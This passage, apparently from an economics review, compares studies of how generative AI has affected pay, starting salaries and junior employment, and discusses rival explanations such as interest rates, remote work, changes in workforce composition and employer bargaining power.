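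Meng and Chen also measured the monthly earnings of new hires who stayed for at least a full quarter. Young hires' earnings rose by about 1% in exposed industries and about 5% in others. After subtracting the same gap among older hires, the shortfall was about 2.7% (95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 6% to a rise of 1%). Starting pay may therefore have fallen behind a little, but much less than employment did. The figures exclude people whose jobs ended quickly, and they could also reflect a change in the jobs that these industries filled.

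The relative loss of employment was about 20% in state and industry combinations with above-average union membership, compared with 15% elsewhere. One would expect this difference if unions protect the pay of existing staff and employers respond by hiring less. However, Meng and Chen added this comparison after seeing their main results, and unionised industries differ from others in many ways.

Meng and Chen also studied occupations, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Between July 2025 and September 2026, young workers' employment in exposed occupations was about 12% lower than before ChatGPT by the same relative measure. But the actual number of young workers in those occupations was flat, and the gap came from growth in other occupations and among older workers. When Meng and Chen gave small and large occupations equal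 weight within each state, the gap shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically significant. The survey includes few young people in any one occupation, so it provides only weak support for the payroll results.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not, instead of relying on how exposed each occupation is to AI. They used Revelio's records of 66 million workers at about 281,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up only 3.7% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

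Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others within six quarters, while senior employment grew faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. The result was about the same when the researchers compared junior and senior staff within each firm, which removes the effect of a general hiring freeze. At adopters, junior jobs also fell by about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.

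Lower hiring explains most of the decline in junior employment at firms that adopted AI. Juniors at these firms became less likely to leave than those at other firms, and slightly more likely to be promoted. Hosseini and Lichtinger also matched job advertisements to lists of tasks and found that adopters were removing AI-exposed tasks from junior positions. This suggests firms were changing what juniors do as well as how many they employed.

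The method misses firms whose staff use AI without an official project. If AI also reduced junior hiring at those firms, the comparison understates its effect. But adopters are larger and were already adding senior staff faster, so they may have reacted differently to other events after 2022. The study also cannot show how much junior employment fell across the economy, because people whom adopters turned away may have found jobs elsewhere.

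### Interest rates, remote work and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates usually reduce hiring. Economists including Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have suggested this as an explanation for the fall in junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it using estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. The most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for sensitivity only reduced the gap among young workers from 17.9 points to 17.8.

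The test is not conclusive, because the estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, also noted that the estimates do not distinguish young workers from older ones. Two other studies give their view some support. Tucker estimated that interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but not the sudden drop in hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that unexpected rate changes affected juniors at AI-adopting firms more than juniors elsewhere. Interest rates probably contributed, but the gap has continued to widen since they peaked.

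The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom is a weaker explanation. Removing technology firms from the study made the gap only slightly smaller, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the effect remains without them.

The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. Juniors learn a lot from colleagues who sit nearby, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less training. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in Revelio's data that once they accounted for remote work, AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's seniority levels to identify juniors, while Brynjolfsson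 and colleagues used age.

In the ADP data, the junior share of hires fell by 1.06 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure between 2019 and 2025. But 0.48 points of that fall had happened by 2022, so the link between AI exposure and junior hiring partly reflects something that predates ChatGPT. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists provide better evidence that remote work is not the full explanation, because they are exposed to AI but can rarely work from home. In occupations like these, young workers' employment also grew more slowly where exposure was higher.

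Remote work may matter more for graduates in general than for the gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. The technology company IntuitionLabs quotes a June 2026 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that remote work could explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young college graduates. That rise began before AI spread widely.

The studies also disagree about when the decline began. Tucker dates it to the months after ChatGPT's release, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger. In the ADP data, once the researchers account for changes that affect a whole firm, the fall becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. The Current Population Survey shows almost no gap until mid-2025. Few firms could have automated much junior work by early 2023, but Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that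 employers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, which is easier than hiring people and dismissing them later. If those employers expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover, but by June 2026 the payroll data showed no sign of this.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The rest of the gap is jobs that the trend predicted but employers never added. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

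This fits the payroll evidence on hiring, but the estimate covers workers of all ages and depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. Higher interest rates or slower labour-force growth would also have pushed employment below that trend, so the 1.5 million is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) gave several reasons for the decline in finance, information and professional services since late 2022, including automation and firms' efforts to correct pandemic overhiring.

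The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) doubts that AI is the main problem even for young graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* series reports that 85% of them work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, and that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. EPI blames a low rate of hiring across the economy. Low hiring probably explains much of the general weakness, but it does not explain why young workers have done worse in AI-exposed occupations than in others. Rising unemployment among people without degrees is only weak evidence against an AI effect, since many exposed jobs, such as customer service and clerical work, don't require a degree.

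## Studies that find no change or higher pay, and why results differ

Researchers in Denmark have found no effect of AI chatbots on pay or employment, and several US studies have found that pay rose faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Most of the US gains shrink or disappear once researchers account for changes in who holds the jobs. These results differ from those in the previous two sections partly because the studies use different dates, pay measures and comparison groups, and partly because the datasets themselves conflict.

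### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

Most studies infer AI use from a person's occupation, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited to each round completed the survey. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

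By then chatbots were common at work. About 43% of employers encouraged their use and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one for work, 28% used one daily, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

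Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out an average effect of chatbots on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. Chatbot users earned more than similar people in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it did not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT and have not changed since. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, although those estimates are less precise.

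Total hours and pay changed no differently at employers who encouraged chatbots than at other employers. Early-career employment had fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, much as in the United States, but it fell no faster at these employers. The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of their jobs. Even if the share had fallen that much at all of the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the overall share would have dropped by only about 0.14 points. It dropped by about 0.6 points, so employers' encouragement could explain at most a quarter of the decline.

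### Why saved time hardly reaches pay

Humlum and Vestergaard's main explanation is that workers and employers use the saved time within the same job. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on new kinds of work where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where employers did not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or complying with rules about it. Teachers, for example, reported having to detect homework written by AI. If a teacher saves half an hour on lesson plans and spends it checking essays, the school has no obvious reason to pay more.

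The researchers also consider whether employers may not reward the use of tools they never asked for. Workers may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting, or they may overestimate how much time they save. Rigid pay is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the results were similar for software developers and marketers, who negotiate individually, and for teachers, whose pay is set by central agreements. Workers' own impressions match the records, with 97.7% of users saying that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

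The only change was that chatbot users became more likely to have moved into a new occupation, particularly IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings. Too few people switched to affect average earnings. People also often change occupation because the new job pays better, so AI may have contributed little to those 12 points.

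### What the Danish results leave open

The study compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, so, like the comparisons between occupations, it would miss any effect that chatbots had equally on both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard think such an effect is unlikely because almost no non-users reported an effect on their earnings, and the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all Danish hours and earnings. They also argue that employers who adopt AI can affect workers elsewhere only if they first change their own pay or hiring, and the adopting employers had changed neither. That argument is weaker if employers stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, since they could have done so without adopting it. The researchers acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero.

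Danish institutions may also have limited the effect on pay. In a 2026 article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Makridis and Johnston note that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, compared with about 12% of Americans. But most workers in the 11 occupations also negotiate with their employer each year, so their pay could still have changed. These institutions don't explain the absence of job losses well, since Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones.

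A bigger limitation is that the Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were in common use. In the Revelio data, more than half of the shortfall in US starting pay appeared after 2024, and in the ADP data, the gap in young workers' employment was still widening in 2026. The Danish results are strong evidence that chatbots alone had little effect on pay in their first two years, but they don't cover the effects of agents since then.

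### Studies that find gains

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found one of the largest earnings gains. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS) up to August 2025 and classed an occupation as exposed if an above-median share of its tasks appeared in conversations with Claude. They compared each exposed occupation with a group of less exposed ones, weighted so that the group's earnings had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. Weekly earnings rose by an average of $89 more in the exposed occupations, in 2010 prices (about $130 in 2025 prices). Unemployment rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that AI made workers more productive and raised demand for them.

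A change in how the survey records high pay could account for much of the $89. Until April 2024, the public data recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that amount. Since then, the data have used an average for the top 3% of earners. If 5% of the workers in an occupation are above the old limit and the new rule adds $2,000 a week to each one's recorded pay, the occupation's average recorded pay rises by $100 even if nobody gets a raise. Few cooks or cleaners earn that much, so the change barely affects the less exposed occupations. The sharp rise in exposed workers' earnings came in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the new rule but describe no correction for it.

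The difference is also smaller in the raw figures. Between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the other half, a gap of $45. The study measured unemployment rather than the number of jobs, so it leaves out graduates who never got a first job.

Makridis and Johnston used records that cover over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared the same industries in different states, based on how many of their workers had occupations exposed to AI before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than the oil industry in Oklahoma. By 2024, a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. Those figures imply that pay per worker rose by about 0.9%, and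 a household survey showed a similar rise of about 1% in hourly pay. The gains came where AI helps people work; where it can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly.

These gains began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit early tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but Copilot was available only as a preview that year. A more likely cause is the pandemic boom in technology and online services, which would have favoured places with many programmers with or without AI.

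If the estimates do reflect AI, workers gained, but less than the owners of firms. With wages at 60% of output, a 4.8% rise in the wage bill equals 2.9% of the original output, or 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. The labour share would fall from 60% to about 57%, a smaller drop than the five percentage points that the ProMarket article reports.

An industry can gain overall while its exposed occupations lose. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied US firms between 2010 and 2023. They found that demand for labour fell in occupations whose tasks were more exposed to a firm's AI, but the firm also became more productive and hired more people overall. The two effects largely offset each other. For example, if a firm with 100 exposed workers and 900 others grows enough to need 2% more of everyone, but AI cuts its need for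 exposed workers by 10%, it ends up with about 92 exposed workers and 918 others. A comparison of occupations would show a 10% loss in exposed jobs relative to the others, while a comparison of firms would show a 1% gain in total employment.

Hampole and colleagues also found that an occupation loses less when its exposure to AI is concentrated in a few tasks. If AI can do half of an analyst's tasks completely, the analyst can spend more time on the other half, but if it can do half of every task, there are no unaffected tasks to shift time to. Their data mostly predate generative AI, so the balance between the two effects may be different now.

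### Advertised pay on Indeed

The job site Indeed published figures in September 2026 that seem to contradict the evidence of falling pay. According to Four-Leaf's account of the analysis, *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), advertised US pay rose by about 46% between 2021 and 2026 in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, marketing and banking. It rose by 25% in the least exposed third, such as nursing, cleaning and food service.

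Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) also reports that pay rose by 41% in moderately exposed occupations, so the gap is mostly between the least exposed jobs and everyone else. The article links the rise to a premium for AI skills, but Indeed sorted occupations by how much of their work AI could do or change, not by whether employers wanted AI skills.

The mix of advertised jobs also became more senior. In the most exposed occupations, the share of Indeed's salaried postings for entry-level jobs fell from 29% to 10%, while the share for senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%. If entry-level jobs always paid $50,000, mid-level jobs $80,000 and senior jobs $120,000, this shift alone would raise average advertised pay from about $80,000 to $96,000, or 20%. The least exposed occupations shifted in the same direction, but about a third as much.

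Indeed estimated in three ways how much faster advertised pay grew in AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The difference was 5.7% after adjusting for the mix of occupations and 4.7% for the same job titles over time. It was 2.4% and not statistically significant when the mix of seniority within each occupation was held constant. If AI is the reason employers now advertise for more senior people, this last adjustment removes part of AI's effect. In that case, AI would have raised average advertised pay, but only by removing openings for juniors.

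InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* likewise reports that advertised pay in Indiana rose faster in AI-exposed occupations than in others, while the number of job advertisements fell more. That decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT. Pay offered to new hires may also differ from what current staff earn. In India, IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026) reports that employers advertised large premiums for AI skills, while 54% of workers said their pay was flat or falling.

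Workers whose pay rises relative to others' can still lose purchasing power. Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertised pay across all US occupations rose 2.4% in the year to June 2026 and had lagged behind prices since mid-2025. Advertised pay also rose faster for salaried jobs (2.9%) than for hourly ones (1.7%) in the year to early 2026, a difference that held in nearly all high-paying white-collar sectors (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026).

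### When average pay rises because the workforce changes

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar shift among employed people. They had three language models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do before chatbots, with chatbots, with reasoning models and with agents. They used the CPS to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. Their estimates are for a one-standard-deviation difference in the increase in exposure, roughly the gap between a typical office-support occupation and a typical computer occupation.

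Average real hourly pay rose about 1.9% more in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure to AI. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by more than 4%. Among full-time workers, the share with a degree rose by 1.8 percentage points and the share under 30 fell by 1.6 points. When the researchers compared workers with the same characteristics, the estimated effect on pay was −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3% to +1.2%. They conclude that average pay rose because the workforce in these occupations had become older and more educated.

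A rough calculation supports this. If half of an occupation's workers are graduates who earn 40% more than the others, and a fifth are under 30 and earn 30% less than older colleagues, the two shifts would raise average pay by about 1.1%, more than half of the rise. Exposed occupations also lost part-time jobs, which often pay less per hour.

However, the two figures are not fully comparable, because the 1.9% compares two points three years apart, while the −0.1% comes from a model that uses every quarter in between. Average pay in the occupation did not rise in that model either, so the choice of method may explain part of the contrast. The new rule for recording high pay also took effect during those three years and could have added to the rise. Dominski and colleagues call the increase in average pay the least robust of their main results. They found no sign that AI has raised pay for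 a given type of worker, but their data are too imprecise to rule out a 1% loss.

Their results for jobs are firmer. They found no detectable change in total employment in exposed occupations, but employment among workers under 30 fell, and that result held in most of their checks. Office and administrative support, especially customer service, accounted for 42% of the decline, and computer occupations for only 2%. The decline was largest among young people without a degree. Unemployment among young workers did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

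### How the main studies compare

In the table, "task ratings" are the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues. The data are from the United States unless another country is named.

| Study and last data | Pay measured | Exposure measured by | Compared with | Result for pay | Result for jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, federal survey, May 2025 | Median pay of all workers | Task ratings | Less exposed occupations in the same industry | −4.9% | No detectable change |
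| Azar and colleagues, Revelio, June 2026 | Starting and advertised pay | Task ratings | Less exposed occupations in the same firm | Starting −10.8%, advertised −8.7% | No rise in long spells without work |
| Edlich and Slok, 2025 | Real pay of all workers | Use of Claude | Less exposed occupations | −6.7% | No detectable change |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP, June 2026 | Base pay, including starting pay | Task ratings | Less exposed occupations | Little difference | −19% at ages 22–25 |
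| Meng and Chen, end of 2025 | Monthly earnings of new hires | Industry's exposure | Other industries and older workers | −2.7%, not significant | −16% at ages 22–24 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, December 2024 | All earnings | Survey of chatbot use | Non-users, or other workplaces, in the same occupation | No effect above 2% | No effect above 2% on hours |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 | Average weekly earnings | Tasks seen in Claude conversations | Weighted group of less exposed occupations | +$89 a week in 2010 prices | Unemployment +0.2 points |
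| Makridis and Johnston, 2024 | Wage bill and hourly pay | Industry's mix of occupations | Less exposed industries across states | About +1% an hour | +3.9% |
| Indeed, as reported by Four-Leaf, 2026 | Advertised pay | Skills AI could perform or change | Less exposed occupations | +2.4% to +5.7% | Entry-level share of postings down from 29% to 10% |
| Dominski and colleagues, June 2026 | Hourly earnings | Change in AI-rated exposure | Occupations with similar workforces | Average +1.9%, similar workers −0.1% | Under 30 −8%, total unclear |

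The percentages are on different scales because Azar and colleagues compare occupations near the two ends of the exposure range, while Dominski and colleagues report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. In the Dominski study, the most and least exposed quarters of occupations are 2.6 standard deviations apart, so its estimate implies that the most exposed quarter has about 19% fewer workers under 30 than it would if their number had kept pace with the least exposed quarter. This is close to the ADP result, and it comes from a survey that does not depend on which firms use ADP.

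The Danish study may have found no effect where others found losses because it ended in 2024 and compared AI users with non-users, rather than measuring whether their whole occupation fell behind. It did find the same decline in early-career jobs that US researchers have reported, and the dispute is about whether AI caused it.

The Danish results still conflict with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell by about 9% at US firms that adopted AI. The US adopters had advertised for someone to build AI into their work, a much bigger commitment than that of the Danish adopters, which encouraged staff to use chatbots. Deeper adoption may reduce junior employment where chatbots alone do not, but the US adopters could also have differed from other firms in ways unrelated to AI.

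A shift towards more experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI explains much of the evidence of higher pay. The shift appears in both Indeed's advertisements and the CPS, and the pay gains in both become small or insignificant after researchers adjust for it. Makridis and Johnston's result needs a different explanation because they measured whole industries, which can grow while some of their occupations shrink.

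### The conflict over starting pay

These differences do not explain why starting pay has held up in ADP's payroll records but has fallen in Revelio's data by 10.8% relative to less exposed jobs. Both sources cover the United States up to June 2026, and both studies use the 2023 task ratings. Revelio uses a model to estimate starting salaries, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because advertised pay fell by almost as much.

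Indeed's data show advertised pay rising in exposed jobs, whereas the Revelio estimate is negative. They also show exposed occupations shifting strongly away from junior positions, which casts doubt on the idea that a shift towards such positions explains the size of the Revelio estimate. The two sources may cover different employers, and pay-transparency laws have changed which jobs list a salary, but neither clearly explains why the results have opposite signs.

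The results may differ because a larger share of exposed workers now start at better-paying firms. Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm, while the ADP and Indeed pay figures compare occupations across firms. Suppose one firm starts analysts at $60,000 and another at $80,000, and each hires half of them. Average starting pay is $70,000. Both firms then cut their offers by 5%, to $57,000 and $76,000, but the better-paying firm now hires two thirds of the analysts. The average is still about $70,000, although both offers have fallen. This could happen if low-paying firms stopped hiring sooner, but there is no direct evidence yet that they did.

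Federal earnings records provide a partial check because they show what employers actually paid. The 2.7% shortfall that Meng and Chen found among young hires lies between the ADP and Revelio results, and its confidence interval excludes a fall as large as 10.8%. The estimate may understate the fall in exposed occupations because it covers whole industries and subtracts any change among older hires. A shortfall of a few percent in starting pay therefore seems more likely than no change or a fall of more than a tenth. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison within firms, using ADP's records of actual starting pay. ADP withholds the firms' names, but its records show which workers share an employer.

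## Fewer outside offers and weaker bargaining power

AI can lower a worker's pay even if the worker's employer never uses it. An accountant earning $80,000 can ask for a raise if a rival firm would pay $85,000. If the rival uses AI for much of its bookkeeping and has stopped recruiting, the accountant's employer can refuse the raise with little risk of losing the accountant. A worker's outside option is the best job or income they could get by leaving. When outside options get worse, pay can fall behind even if everyone keeps their job. Azar and colleagues offer this as a reason they found lower pay in occupations exposed to AI without a detectable fall in employment.

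### How the threat to leave affects pay

If workers could change jobs instantly and at no cost, an employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose its whole staff. In practice most people would stay, because they like their colleagues, live nearby or don't know what other firms pay. This gives employers some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony. The extent of that power depends on ε, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm: the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows if it pays 1% more. A firm that maximises profit sets pay so that:

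relative markdown = (what a worker adds to revenue − pay) / pay = 1 / ε

Suppose each worker adds $100,000 and ε is 4. The markdown is then 25% of pay, so pay is $80,000. If a firm with 100 workers raised pay by 1%, it would spend an extra $80,000 on its current staff. It would also gain four workers, each bringing in about $20,000 more than their pay. The gain equals the cost, so the firm has no reason to pay more.

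If ε falls to 3 because fewer rivals are hiring, the same raise attracts only three workers and loses money. The markdown rises to 33% and pay falls to $75,000, although each worker is as productive as before. Pay could fall even if AI made the workers more productive. If each one added $105,000, pay would be only $78,750.

### Fewer moves between employers

Azar and colleagues tested whether outside options had worsened by applying their starting-pay comparison to departures in the Revelio data. The table shows how the change after ChatGPT's release differed between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure.

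| Annual rate | Change (percentage points) | Relative to the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| All departures | −3.0 | −18.6% |
| Moves to another job within 90 days | −2.8 | −28.8% |
| No new job within 90 days | −0.2 (not significant) | −3.9% |

These figures imply that about 97 of every 1,000 workers used to move directly to another job each year, and that the number fell by 28 in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. ADP's payroll records also show fewer departures. Revelio's data may miss some people who lost their jobs, though, because workers can keep an old job listed on their profiles for months.

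Fewer job moves reduce pay growth directly because people often change jobs to earn more. If each move brought a 10% raise, 28 fewer moves per 1,000 workers would slow average pay growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The effect on people who stay could be larger, since their employers have fewer rival offers to match. Such an effect would be consistent with the ADP data, in which pay grew more slowly for job-stayers in exposed occupations.

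Other details fit this explanation less well. Departures fell in every age and seniority group, but Azar and colleagues found no significant fall in starting pay for senior positions. Either the loss of outside offers has not yet affected senior pay, or senior workers moved less for other reasons. Like starting pay, departures began to fall in 2023, which seems early for an effect of AI.

### Pay and the decision to leave

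If workers have fewer alternatives, a low salary should drive fewer of them away. Azar and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly departures respond to the pay that firms advertise. A firm may raise its offers when many people are leaving, so simply comparing pay with departures would be misleading. To avoid this, the researchers randomly split occupations into two groups and used each firm's general pay level in one group to predict its pay in the other. For example, a bank that pays its lawyers well probably pays its analysts well too.

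On average, 1% higher pay went with about 2.3% fewer departures, so a firm that loses 160 of its 1,000 workers a year would lose about 156 if it paid 1% more. Junior workers responded less to pay than mid-level and senior ones. Their starting pay also fell most, as one would expect if employers worried less about losing them, although the researchers caution that this does not prove a causal link.

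After ChatGPT's release, departures became less responsive to pay at every level of exposure, with the largest change in the most exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues used these estimates to calculate markdowns. The next table gives the results for the two ends of the exposure range, and its last row shows the implied effect on pay if workers' contribution to revenue had not changed.

| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
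|---|---|---|
| Fewer departures for 1% higher pay, before | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Fewer departures for 1% higher pay, after | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Implied markdown, before | 27% | 10% |
| Implied markdown, after | 37% | 17% |
| Increase in the markdown | 38% | 75% |
| Implied change in pay | −7.4% | −6.2% |

The 75% increase looks large partly because the markdown in the most exposed jobs started small. Taken literally, the figures imply a slightly bigger pay loss in the least exposed fifth, so they cannot explain why pay in exposed jobs fell behind pay in other jobs. AI may have affected both groups, since even the least exposed fifth has an average exposure score of about 0.4 in this sample of office-based industries. But something unrelated to AI may also have weakened workers' position across all these jobs.

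Azar and colleagues call the markdowns an "illustrative calibration" because they did not measure what any worker adds to revenue. They estimated only how pay affects departures. To calculate ε, they assumed that higher pay attracts new workers as strongly as it retains existing ones, so they doubled their estimate. They also assumed that firms follow the markdown formula. Many firms don't, because they bargain with staff, pay extra to motivate them or keep salaries similar among colleagues.

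A general hiring slump could produce the same pattern. Earlier research that Azar and colleagues cite found that departures respond less to pay when jobs are scarce, and more when employers compete for workers, as they did after the pandemic. US hiring has slowed since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Azar and colleagues adjust for yearly changes in how many people leave each occupation, but a slump can also change how much pay affects the decision to leave.

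The researchers accept that their results could arise without a separate increase in employers' power. AI could have reduced demand for exposed work, employers could have become choosier, or workers could have found it hard to move into less exposed jobs. Each of these would leave workers with fewer offers and let firms pay less without losing staff. If the cause is mainly a slump, workers should regain some bargaining power when hiring recovers.

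### When automation is only a threat

An employer's alternatives matter in pay talks too. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models a firm that can fill a job with either a machine or a worker. The firm first learns how much it would cost to automate the unfilled job. If the cost is low enough, it installs a machine. Otherwise it looks for a worker, and they bargain over pay. If they fail to agree, the firm keeps the vacancy and may automate it later, so it has less need to make a generous offer.

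A simplified version of the bargain is:

pay = worker's fallback + worker's share × (what the worker adds − worker's fallback − employer's fallback)

Suppose a worker adds $100,000 in value, could earn $60,000 elsewhere, and gets half of the gain from a deal. If the employer has no alternative, pay is $80,000. If the employer expects to make $10,000 by automating the job instead, pay falls to $75,000, even though the employer still hires the worker. Pay would also fall to $75,000 if the employer had no alternative but the worker could earn only $50,000 elsewhere. If both changes happened, pay would be $70,000.

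The option to automate also makes a vacancy more valuable, so firms in the model create more vacancies. This counters the loss of jobs to machines, and overall employment can rise or fall. The threat of automation could therefore hold down pay even while employment grows.

Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018. In those data, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages. The model reproduces this, but in a version without automation the ratio fluctuates only about 9 times as much as wages. The threat of automation could therefore explain why pay rose so little when unemployment was low. However, Leduc and Liu inferred the threat from national statistics and did not observe any pay negotiations. The published version (Leduc and Liu, 2024) keeps the same argument.

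*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) provides more direct evidence. It compares US survey data on wages with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Workers in occupations that were easier to automate earned less, and their pay rose less with experience. Arnoud concludes that automation can affect many workers' pay even if few firms adopt it. But these occupations differ from others in many ways, and the index cannot fully separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the threat of automation.

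The effect was stronger where unions were stronger, which follows from the bargaining formula. If a union wins workers 70% of the gain instead of 50%, pay in the example starts at $88,000 and falls to $81,000 once the employer can automate. Union members lose $7,000 instead of $5,000 because they were getting a larger share of the gain, but they still earn more than workers without a union.

### Jobs that pay a premium

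Some employers pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union agreement, a licensing rule or a policy of paying well to motivate staff. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025) that firms are especially likely to automate jobs that pay rents, because they save more money that way.

Suppose a clerk earns $67,500 a year, a 35% premium over the $50,000 the clerk could earn elsewhere. A machine that does the work for $60,000 a year saves the firm $7,500, so the firm buys it. The clerk takes another job at $50,000 and loses $17,500 a year. The same machine would not have replaced a clerk who earned $50,000. The economy is $10,000 a year worse off, because the firm spends $60,000 on a machine to free up a worker who produces only $50,000 elsewhere. The clerk's job has disappeared from the firm's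 records, but in national statistics the clerk is still employed and earns less.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of similar workers exposed to automation, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs that pay a premium are likely to be. They also identified such jobs more directly, by looking for industries and occupations that pay similar workers more, where few people quit, or where people who lose their jobs take large pay cuts. Automation moved exposed workers out of these jobs, which had paid about 35% more on average than the workers' alternatives.

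This loss accounts for about a fifth of the relative pay decline among exposed groups. Most of the rest came from lower demand for their work. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that automation raised productivity by 3% by lowering costs, but that 60% to 90% of this gain was lost because firms had replaced people who were expensive to employ though not scarce.

The study covers industrial robots and earlier office software, so it does not show that generative AI has the same effect. But white-collar workers could be vulnerable if their pay includes a premium for working at a large bank or technology company. Azar and colleagues found the largest falls in starting pay in the information sector and at large firms, which is consistent with workers losing that premium, but they did not test for this.

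Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that monopsony can also lead to too much automation. If a firm must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, hiring that worker costs more than their salary. An employer with more wage-setting power may therefore hire fewer people as well as pay them less.

### Employer power or technology

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that weak bargaining power is the main problem and technology a distraction from it. They attribute decades of slow wage growth to policy decisions that gave employers far more power than typical workers. Their examples include the decline of unions and the falling real value of the federal minimum wage. They think the best policy on AI is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

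Acemoglu and Restrepo give technology a much larger role, attributing 52% of the growth in pay inequality between groups of US workers since 1980 to automation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology had little to do with workers' difficulties, though it does not directly refute Bivens and Zipperer, who focus on slow wage growth for most workers rather than inequality between groups.

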